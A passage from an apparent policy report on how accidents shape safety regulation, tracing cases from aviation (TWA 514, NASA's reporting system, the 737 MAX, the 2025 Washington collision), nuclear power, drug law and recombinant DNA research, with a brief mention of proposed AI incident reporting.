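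Crashes also lead to action more readily than the industry's other problems. Flight delays rose by 33% in the 1990s, but airlines could often avoid new rules by promising voluntary improvements. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and recommends changes but cannot impose them. The Federal Aviation Administration decides which recommendations become rules. Because both agencies already exist when a crash happens, nobody has to create an authority to respond.

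Cobb and Primo worry that in a technology as mature as commercial aviation, one more crash may reveal little about the overall risk, and that searching for its cause can divert money from measures that would save more lives. The search can still find a specific fault worth fixing.

Their book examines three crashes in detail, as well as the attacks of 11 September 2001, so it cannot be used to estimate the share of crashes that lead to new rules. Newer work such as *Policy Shock*, edited by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), has the same limit because it compares policy after major oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises.

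### Three nuclear accidents

Three nuclear power plant accidents allow a closer comparison, because the technology was broadly similar and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed at the time of all three. Their political results were very different.

The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 did little physical harm, but about 140,000 people left the surrounding part of Pennsylvania. According to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, President Carter then appointed a commission whose report led to major reforms at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the existing American regulator. The reforms covered operator training, emergency planning and the design of equipment to account for human error.

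In December 1979 the industry set up its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO writes operating standards, inspects its members' plants and compares their performance, so managers of badly run plants come under pressure from their peers. Judged by the four tests of a standing regime, INPO has permanent staff and a budget and has survived for more than four decades, but it rests on an agreement among companies and has no legal power to close a plant. Three Mile Island therefore strengthened one public authority and led to a private one, but it did not create a new government regulator.

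Abroad, the accident led mainly to study and voluntary measures. From 1982 the IAEA offered to send teams of experts to review a plant's safety, but only if the host country asked.

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments agreed two binding conventions through the IAEA, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. Plant operators later formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, modelled on INPO.

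The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. It led Japan to create a new nuclear regulator, but internationally it led only to a non-binding action plan. Whether an accident appears to have changed policy can therefore depend on whether one counts treaties or national regulators.

The Option Space proposes five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after such an event: a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and a solution is ready. The table applies them to the three accidents.

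| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear source of the harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serious harm across borders | No | Yes | Little |
| Governments' interests aligned | No | Yes | No |
| Binding solution ready | No | Yes | Yes |
| International result | Voluntary reviews | Two conventions | Non-binding plan |

The first two conditions were present every time, so they cannot explain why the results differed, although they may be necessary. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but in 2015 the member states adopted a non-binding declaration instead, so a ready solution was not enough. Alignment matches the results, but analysts mostly infer it from whether governments agreed, which is the same circularity that weakens Kingdon's idea of political will. The evidence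 for the remaining condition, harm across borders, comes from a single accident.

Chernobyl was also unusual in exposing a specific gap in international law, since no rule obliged a country to warn its neighbours. The conventions had filled that gap by 2011, so there was less to add after Fukushima, much as the farm programmes of the 1930s left less to do in the 1950s. In 1986 the Soviet Union had also embarrassed itself by its silence and was starting to open up politically.

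The Option Space discusses two other cases that only partly fit the conditions. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which restricts the chemicals responsible. The UN already had an environment programme working on the issue, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. But negotiators signed before researchers had firmly established what caused the hole, so a clear cause may help without being essential. During Covid-19, the World Health Organization already existed and the harm crossed every border, yet governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. The 2025 agreement has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States is not part of it.

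Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, and these five cases cover at most five of them. The Option Space included events that led to little, which guards against selecting only successes, but it also chose cases that were well documented and often mentioned. It calls its conclusions "a rough map", and they are too rough to predict the effect of the next accident. They also concern treaties, and whether a single government sets up a national regulator may depend on quite different things.

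### How long agencies last

Even an authority created after an incident may not last. The two best-known counts of how long American agencies survive seem to contradict each other. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) listed 175 organisations that existed within the federal government in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85%, still existed in 1973. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) followed agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 62% had been terminated by 1997.

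Much of the disagreement comes from when each count starts. Kaufman began with agencies that existed in 1923, many of which had already survived their riskiest early years. He also missed any agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973, including many from the New Deal and the Second World War. Lewis counted agencies from their creation, so his figures include the short-lived ones.

Both results could be true of the same government. Imagine one that creates ten agencies every year, of which six last five years and four last indefinitely. After fifty years it has 200 permanent agencies and 30 temporary ones. Someone who lists all 230 and comes back half a century later will find 200 of them, or 87%, still there. Someone who follows every new agency from its creation will see 60% of them disappear. (These numbers are chosen to come out close to the real ones.)

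Findings about survival also depend on how it is defined. Kaufman counted an organisation as surviving if it kept a continuous identity, even if its name, its duties or the department above it changed. Because steamboat inspection changed names, one researcher could record it as surviving for more than ninety years and another could record it as a series of terminations. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) still exists, but it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of 2001. Birkland thinks the move made its work on preventing disaster damage much less effective.

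Lewis's count is the better guide for a newly created authority, which has no record of survival yet. But neither researcher separated agencies founded after incidents from the rest, so their figures don't show whether that origin helps an agency last. Lewis found that agencies were less likely to last when political control changed hands.

FEMA started Project Impact in 1997 to help communities reduce damage before disasters struck. When an earthquake hit Washington State in 2001, supporters credited the programme with limiting the damage in Seattle. The new Bush administration ended it that year, calling it ineffective, and members of Congress tried but failed to restore $25 million of its funding. Birkland thinks it was easy to end partly because FEMA's director had created it on his own initiative and no law required it.

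## Case histories from aviation

The United States has had a federal authority for aviation safety since 1926, under half a dozen names. Crashes preceded most of the main American aviation laws, but in most cases somebody had already worked out much of the law before the crash. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, gives the usual account of how safety authorities get their powers, calling the history of high-tech regulation "a path studded with incidents" and crediting aviation's detailed rules and good safety record to what people learned from crashes.

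### The industry asks for a regulator

In the early 1920s the federal government did not license civilian pilots or inspect their aircraft. Many pilots flew surplus warplanes and sold rides at fairs, and their crashes scared off passengers, insurers and investors. Aircraft makers and the first airlines therefore asked for federal regulation. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, supported them, but Congress debated several bills without passing one.

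A military disaster helped end the delay. In September 1925 the Navy airship Shenandoah broke up in a storm, killing 14 men, and the Army officer Billy Mitchell publicly accused his superiors of criminal negligence. President Coolidge appointed a board to study aviation. Its recommendations included a civil aviation bureau in Hoover's Commerce Department, which Hoover and the industry already wanted. Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926.

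The Department of Commerce could now license pilots, certify aircraft and set traffic rules. It also had to promote aviation, run the beacons that guided pilots, and investigate crashes. *Plane Crashes and Public Policy* describes the arrangement as a "regulatory partnership" with the industry. Steamboat owners got an inspection service only after decades of explosions, but aviation got its regulator within about a decade of the first scheduled passenger service, largely because the companies expected to gain from regulation.

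### The crash that killed a senator

On 6 May 1935 a TWA airliner, low on fuel in bad weather, crashed in Missouri, killing Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico and four other people. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Air Commerce investigated and blamed the weather forecast, the pilot and the airline's ground staff. But the Bureau also ran the navigation aids on the route, and in 1936 a Senate committee concluded that these had failed. Many people in aviation thought the committee was unfair. The dispute was hard to settle because the Bureau had been judging its own equipment.

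The crash strengthened support for an existing plan. In January 1935 a federal commission, created after a scandal over airmail contracts, had recommended an independent agency for civil aviation. The airlines also wanted a new law, mainly because they were losing money and hoped a regulator would limit competition. The Civil Aeronautics Act, which President Roosevelt signed in June 1938, set up an authority to control fares and routes as well as safety. Cutting had died three years earlier, so alarm about the crash can only partly explain the law.

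Congress also created a separate Air Safety Board to investigate accidents. The board was the Act's most direct response to the dispute over Cutting's crash, and the first part to be abolished. In 1940 Roosevelt dissolved it and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules.

### The collisions of 1956 and 1958

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The planes were flying outside controlled airspace, where each crew was responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. A government study group had already warned at the end of 1955 that air traffic control was falling behind, and early in 1956 President Eisenhower had appointed Edward Curtis, a Kodak executive, to plan a modern system.

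In May 1957, Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency. Congress first created a temporary board to develop new equipment. In April 1958, an Air Force fighter hit an airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people. In May, a military training jet hit another airliner over Maryland, killing 12. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for the new agency the day after the Maryland collision, and Eisenhower signed it as the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August.

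Congress could move that fast because Curtis had done the design work. Military and civilian controllers managed traffic separately in the same sky. The 1958 collisions exposed this as a central problem, which the 1956 Grand Canyon collision had not done because it involved no military aircraft. The new Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), took charge of airspace for both military and civilian traffic and gained the power to write safety rules.

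The Civil Aeronautics Board kept responsibility for investigating accidents until 1967, when the work passed to the new National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB at first relied for administration on the Department of Transportation, which included the FAA. Congress made the NTSB fully independent, effective April 1975.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was flying from Columbus, Ohio, to Washington's National Airport. Flights could not land there, so the crew diverted to Dulles Airport in Virginia. When the plane was still 44 nautical miles out, a controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The side-view diagram on the crew's chart showed 1,800 feet, which was safe only on the last part of the route. The captain took this as the altitude to descend to, and the first officer started down at once.

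A few minutes later the captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet for a nearby stretch. He decided the minimum did not apply because the aircraft was not on that stretch. The 727 hit a mountain at about 1,675 feet, and all 92 people aboard died.

Neither the crew nor the controller knew what the other was assuming. The crew believed that a controller following them on radar would not clear them to descend until they were past the high ground, while the controller expected them to keep to the altitudes on the chart.

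The FAA had known about this confusion for years. The Air Force questioned the procedure in 1967, and TWA itself warned the FAA in July 1970 that the ambiguity could lead to disaster. That December the FAA issued a notice telling controllers to guard against misunderstandings, but cancelled it six months later. The FAA was still exchanging letters with the Air Force about the procedure ten days after the crash.

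In October 1974, six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew had a near miss on the same approach when they descended to 1,800 feet too early. They landed safely, later worked out their mistake, and reported it through a programme United had started that January, which let pilots report hazards to the company anonymously and without punishment.

United contacted the Dulles control tower and came to believe that controllers would start clearing flights later in the approach and watching them on radar when they could. It asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and they all read it correctly. United then decided it had nothing to recommend to the FAA. It sent its crews a notice warning that "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their own altitude.

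Accounts differ on how much the FAA was told. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) reports that United notified the FAA, while the NTSB recorded only the contact with the tower. According to AOPA, the American private pilots' association, the FAA replied that it did not know what to do with the information. In every account, the warning did not reach other airlines. TWA's managers had understood the general danger since 1970 but did not know it had almost killed a crew at Dulles.

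### Who should receive the reports

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing testified that pilots and controllers kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment, and asked for a reporting system with immunity. In the spring of 1975 the FAA announced one. According to AOPA, the system received no reports in six months. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, told the FAA that such a system could not work if the FAA received the information.

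The FAA then turned to NASA, which did aviation research and could not punish anyone. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, the system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards.

This is about as close to an experiment as the history of aviation regulation offers. The FAA had already promised not to punish people who reported, so the main change was that reports now went to NASA. The comparison is imperfect because some pilots may have waited for NASA once the August agreement was signed, and because NASA took time to design its system and win over the unions.

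Reports now go through these steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of what happened. The form has a strip with the sender's name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If so, it passes the report on with the name attached: crimes go to the Department of Justice and the FAA, accidents to the NTSB and the FAA.
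3. For all other reports, an analyst can use the strip to contact the sender with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and sends it back, without keeping a copy.
4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the sender or other people in the report.
5. It sends urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them. It also publishes selected reports in a database and a monthly newsletter.

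FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the legal protection a pilot gets for sending a report. The FAA cannot use the report as evidence. If it learns of the violation another way, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if certain conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent, the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years, and the pilot must prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it. The stamped strip, which only the pilot has, serves as this proof.

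The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme.

The ten-day deadline encourages reporting because pilots often cannot find out in that time whether the FAA has noticed anything. A careful pilot therefore reports every time. At first, people who reported had immunity from disciplinary action, but in 1979 the FAA's head announced plans to change the programme. Today the waiver removes only the penalty, and any finding of a violation stands.

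NASA's paper *ASRS*, which argues for this kind of system, also explains why company programmes like United's are not enough. Liability concerns can distort a company's own inquiry, and the company may be tempted to bury findings that make it look bad. Nobody else learns anything unless the company shares its data. The paper concedes that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, so a rise in their number does not necessarily mean more danger.

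By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is about one alert for every 280 reports, compared with one for every 11 in the first quarter. Pilots probably file many of today's reports to get the waiver for routine slips. NASA says the system contributed to several reforms, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments, but accepts that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

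### Why the investigator is separate

An FAA inspector who learns of a pilot's mistake may have to act against the pilot's licence. NTSB investigators look for causes and cannot fine anyone, and federal law keeps the Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Witnesses therefore have less to lose by being frank with them. The protection is only partial, because the FAA takes part in the Board's investigations and can act on facts that come out. People involved in an accident also get no waiver through NASA. (Studies in other fields test more directly whether such protections make people more candid.)

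Separating investigators from the regulator has a clearer effect on what they can say about it. The FAA certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and runs air traffic control, so its own decisions are often among the possible causes of a crash. At the hearing on Flight 514, FAA officials testified that they had not known pilots might misunderstand the clearance. The NTSB found that the evidence contradicted them and listed the FAA's failure to act as a contributing factor. In 1935, the Bureau of Air Commerce was the regulator and also wrote the accident report.

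Two of the independent board's five members dissented on the cause of the Flight 514 crash. They saw no general confusion over terms. They thought the controller had failed to apply an existing rule and the pilot should have asked for clarification. The FAA still required controllers to state altitude limits on this kind of approach and airlines to install ground proximity warning systems.

The drawback of keeping the NTSB separate from the FAA is that the FAA can reject the NTSB's recommendations. Until 1996, the FAA also had a legal duty to promote the airline industry.

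### The Colgan crash and the 1,500-hour rule

In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. When the stall warning went off, the captain pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. In August 2010 Congress passed a law that, among other things, raised the minimum flying experience for airline first officers from 250 hours to 1,500.

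Both Colgan pilots had more than 2,000 hours, so the 1,500-hour rule would not have kept either out of the cockpit. The NTSB had concentrated on stall training, fatigue and airlines' checks of pilots' records. Congress took the 1,500-hour figure from the licence that captains already had to hold. This was a ready-made solution of the kind Kingdon describes, but it had been developed for a different problem.

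The families of the victims and the main pilots' union defend the rule, and point out that American airlines went almost sixteen years without another crash on that scale. Regional airlines blame it for pilot shortages and argue that hundreds of hours alone in a light aircraft teach little about handling an airliner in a stall. The safety record doesn't show which side is right, because the same law also led to changes in training, rest and record checks. Those measures address the causes of the crash more directly than the rule does, and they deserve at least as much credit.

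The rule has proved hard to remove. The FAA allows fewer flight hours for former military pilots and graduates of approved aviation courses, but in 2022 it refused a regional airline's request to hire graduates with 750 hours from the airline's own academy.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In each crash, a single faulty sensor set off software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manual.

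American law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, because the agency has too few engineers to check everything itself. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the change. The FAA depended on Boeing for information that it had reasons to withhold, and a voluntary reporting system for pilots could not make up for that.

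The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely, but their report left out important details. After the crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Boeing was still working on it when the second crash happened, 132 days after the first.

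A law enacted in October 2018, just before the first crash, encouraged the FAA to delegate more of its work, even though the Transportation Department's inspector general had criticised the agency's oversight of delegation for years. In December 2020 Congress tightened that oversight with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it, and managers who put improper pressure on them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their systems. The Act kept delegation in place and created no new authority.

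### The 2025 collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that the Army had left the equipment off for security reasons, although this was a training flight, and that investigators found it was not working anyway.

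The NTSB soon found records showing that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile and 400 feet of altitude of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. In 1974, no channel existed for passing United's warning to the people who needed it, but the FAA had access to these records before the collision and did not act on them.

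The main remedy, requiring ADS-B In, was also an old proposal. Aircraft in busy airspace must already carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions of other aircraft, is optional. The NTSB had repeatedly recommended making ADS-B In compulsory, and its chair, Jennifer Homendy, has said that it would have prevented this collision. In a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell spoke of "17 years of delay" over the technology.

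Congress was slow to pass a law after 67 deaths, even though a solution was ready. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In, in December 2025, but the bill fell one vote short in the House in February 2026, according to California Insider (2026). In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, 396 to 10. AEA's *When ROTOR Meets ALERT* notes that the NTSB had made 50 recommendations and that the House bill was meant to address all of them. But victims' families told CBS News that the House bill relied on technology that was not ready for the market, so airlines would ask for waivers and Congress would face pressure to delay.

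Negotiators agreed the civilian terms in November 2026 and the military ones on 7 December. The deal described in Walsh's *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026) would require aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out to have ADS-B In as well by the end of 2031, almost seven years after the collision. The military could no longer switch off its broadcasts on routine or proficiency flights. The FAA would review helicopter routes across the country and open an office to coordinate with the Defense Department, and an expert panel would examine how well the FAA manages safety. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) also lists yearly compliance reviews for agencies that use the remaining exemption.

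The negotiators announced their deal 22 months after the collision over Washington. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final text, which the committee leaders expected to attach to a larger year-end bill. A delay this long is not unusual. Congress took about 26 months to pass the main law after the Grand Canyon collision, and about as long after the Lion Air crash.

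## Case histories from medicines and biotechnology

Most American drug laws followed poisonings, while the country's rules on genetic engineering came before the technology had hurt anyone. Comparing them gives some idea of whether rules written before any harm last as well as rules written after it.

### Contaminated serum, 1901

In the 1890s doctors began treating diphtheria with antitoxin, a serum from the blood of specially injected horses. In 1901 a five-year-old girl in St. Louis died of tetanus after receiving it. *Biologics Centennial* (Junod, 2002) traces her death to a horse named Jim, which had produced more than 30 quarts of serum before it caught tetanus. The city destroyed the horse, but two officials allowed some of the contaminated serum to be distributed, and twelve more children died. Soon afterwards, contaminated smallpox vaccine killed nine children in New Jersey.

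President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Biologics Control Act on 1 July 1902. It required makers of vaccines and serums to hold a federal licence and observe expiry dates, and a board of three surgeons general wrote the detailed rules.

This case fits Kingdon's idea of ready solutions less well than the aviation cases do. Doctors and journalists had worried about the new products for some time, but Junod reports that nobody had done more than talk. The medical society of the District of Columbia proposed the law, and Congress passed it within months of the deaths, without consulting the Public Health Service, which had been considering its own bill. The press hardly noticed. The law was probably easier to pass quickly because the bill was narrow and the industry was young.

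The Act covered products sold across state or national borders. St. Louis had distributed its serum within the city, so the law might not have applied to the incident that did most to prompt it. The law has lasted, and responsibility for licensing passed to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1948 and to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1972.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937

The FDA spent much of the 1930s trying to replace the drug law of 1906, which let it act against adulterated or mislabelled medicines but not against dangerous ones. In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill that FDA officials and government lawyers had drafted with three outside lawyers. Cavers, one of the three, later wrote its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, which describes a five-year campaign of attrition, most of it in committee rooms. Makers of patent medicines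 fought the bill, as did apple growers, who feared limits on pesticide residues. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep control of advertising. The New York Times seems to have put the bill on its front page only once, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

In 1937 the Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its safety, and in September it began shipping 240 gallons of "Elixir Sulfanilamide".

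According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October, and a New York physician told the FDA on the 14th. When inspectors reached Massengill, the company already knew and had sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors asking them to return the product. The telegrams did not mention that it was deadly, and the FDA insisted on a second, stronger message.

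Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists then went looking for bottles. Some of the people they questioned hid what they knew. A South Carolina doctor said he had given the elixir to only five people and none had died, but four of his patients had died. The FDA and other officials recovered all but about six gallons, which killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995). The FDA could seize the product only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. The agency could not have seized it if Massengill had called it a "solution".

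The deaths revived the stalled bill and led Congress to make it stricter. Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even under the earlier versions, which would have let the FDA seize a dangerous drug but not stop it from going on sale. Copeland therefore introduced a separate bill that required a finding of safety before sale, and a House committee added a similar clause to the main bill. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938.

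### Who decides what a disaster means

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, dispute what they call the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event outrages the public and the public pushes politicians to regulate. They argue that somebody first has to interpret the event, and that the FDA did so in 1937. People could have blamed a careless chemist, a reckless company, druggists who sold the elixir without prescriptions, or a misleading label, and each explanation would have supported a different law or none. The FDA blamed the existing law for allowing companies to sell untested drugs.

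*Drugs that will take little lives* (Gaw, 2015) describes how the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, presented the disaster as avoidable in a report on the deaths, and how supporters of the bill redrafted the bill on that basis. The report included a mother's letter to the President about her six-year-old daughter, Joan Nidiffer, with a photograph of the girl. Many newspapers printed the photograph.

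Carpenter developed the argument in a 2010 book, *Reputation and Power*. According to a review by a former FDA employee in the magazine Asterisk, he found that the deaths got limited coverage at first because most of the victims were Black men, and that the public became sympathetic only after the report focused on a white child. Gaw, who cites the same book, writes that most of the victims were children, which may reflect the photograph's influence if the review is right.

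An earlier poisoning supports Carpenter and Sin's point that harm alone isn't enough to produce regulation. In 1930 thousands of Americans lost the full use of their legs after drinking "jake", an adulterated ginger extract that people bought for its alcohol during Prohibition. Scientists set out to identify the poison, and a victims' association claimed 30,000 members. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* records that two partners in a Boston firm received fines and probation, that the victims got no federal compensation and that public policy did not change. Neighbours and even some of the victims blamed the drinkers. Congress also had no drug bill before it in 1930 that the case could have helped. In 1937 the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, listed other dangerous products that had also failed to move Congress to act, among them a drug that had blinded and killed patients for years.

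The agency's diagnosis was self-serving, since it led to more power for the agency, but it was also sound. Ballentine notes that a few simple animal tests, or a look at the published literature, would have shown that the solvent was lethal. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that the 1938 Act hastily locked drug companies into animal testing, which the paper considers a poor guide to human reactions. That may be a fair criticism of later practice, but it is a weak criticism of a law passed in response to a poison that animal tests would have detected.

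It is less clear whether the FDA had long wanted premarket review. According to the Asterisk review, the agency sought the power to approve drugs well before 1937. Cavers, who was present at the drafting, recalls that the drafters were told to keep the existing framework, and he thought a general licensing system was politically hopeless. Both accounts could be true if officials wanted the power but saw no chance of getting it. Either way, the elixir changed what Congress would accept, and the agency had a large part in deciding what to ask for.

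### Thalidomide, 1962

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused thousands of severe birth defects, mainly in Europe. The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer handling the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety until news of the birth defects arrived from Germany late in 1961. Merrell withdrew the application. A small number of American children were still affected, partly because the company had given the drug to doctors for trials, but the country escaped the disaster. (As a graduate student in 1937, Kelsey had helped with the animal studies that identified the poison in the elixir.)

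Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, at first mainly about prices. By the summer of 1962 his reform bill was failing. In July the Washington Post ran a story about Kelsey, the FDA "heroine" who had kept a bad drug off the market. Carpenter found that Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked the story to help the bill. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October. *New Rules for New Drugs* notes that both houses voted for them unanimously.

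Under the 1938 Act, a company could sell a drug after submitting safety data unless the FDA objected. The 1962 amendments required companies to wait for FDA approval. They also required companies to show that a drug worked, and gave the FDA authority over clinical trials. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, whose problem was safety. Like the 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots, it was an existing idea that became law because of an event with a different cause.

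An article from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, disputes the heroic version of this history, noting that the FDA learned of the link to birth defects only when the public did and that the 1938 law had been enough to keep thalidomide off the market. The second point is a good argument against treating the episode as proof that the old law had failed. The escape also looks partly lucky, since Kelsey's doubts delayed approval until the evidence came from abroad.

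For the United States, thalidomide was close to a pure near miss, but it changed the law as much as the elixir had. Unlike with most near misses, people could see what would have happened if Kelsey had given in, because newspapers were printing photographs of the children in Europe.

Britain is a useful comparison because it experienced the disaster itself. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)* describes how Britain responded by creating a Committee on Safety of Drugs and a "yellow card" on which doctors report suspected side effects. The committee had no legal powers and relied on the industry's cooperation until Parliament passed a Medicines Act in 1968. The United States suffered less but got a stronger law sooner, most likely because it already had a drug regulator and a bill in Congress.

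### Asilomar, 1975

Scientists restrained themselves when genetic engineering began. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which can cause tumours in rodents, into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. NIH created the committee that October.

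In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could restart. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier work needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments had to wait. The NIH advisory committee first met straight afterwards, and NIH issued guidelines in June 1976.

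The guidelines are a condition of NIH funding, not a law. Institutions that accept the funding must have a biosafety committee to review experiments and must report accidents. Laboratories currently have 30 days to report significant problems, but must immediately report any clear exposure of a worker at the second of four containment levels (NIH, 2026). At the two highest levels, they must immediately report even possible exposures, so reporting near misses is compulsory there too. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) uses this system as one of the models for a proposed duty on AI companies to report incidents within 24 hours.

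Berg and other admirers of Asilomar credit it with keeping the rules flexible. Nobody knew in 1975 how dangerous the work was. As experience suggested that most of it was safe, NIH relaxed the guidelines repeatedly from 1978 onwards, which would have been much harder with a statute. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977, but none passed. No one has traced an epidemic to this research, but that doesn't show that the precautions were necessary. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later called the whole alarm a mistake.

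Critics object more to how the scientists reached the rules than to the rules themselves. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, which reduced a large public question to a technical one about containment. The people who wanted to do the experiments also judged the risks. A few lawyers attended, and their talk about liability for injuries seems to have focused the participants' attention, but hardly anyone represented laboratory technicians or people living near the laboratories.

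The case of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggests that wider participation was workable. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides. Early in 1977 the city let the research continue under the NIH guidelines plus some precautions of its own. The residents had neither panicked nor simply deferred to the experts. Cambridge is only one city, and an unusually educated one, but its experience weakens the argument that the subject was too technical for outsiders.

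The flexibility and the narrowness probably both came from the group being small and sharing a vocabulary. The group could agree in four days and revise its rules later partly because it had left out the questions on which people disagreed most.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

In the 1980s, the NIH committee took up one of the omitted questions when it began reviewing proposals for gene therapy, which puts working genes into patients. For some years, federally funded trials needed the committee's approval. NIH withdrew that power in 1997 because the FDA also had to authorise each trial, and left the committee to discuss novel proposals in public.

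Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Drugs and a strict diet kept it under control. In September 1999 he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania that was testing the safety of a treatment meant for babies with the fatal form of the disease, so he did not expect to benefit. Doctors infused a modified cold virus carrying the missing gene into his liver. He had a massive immune reaction and died on 17 September, four days after the infusion.

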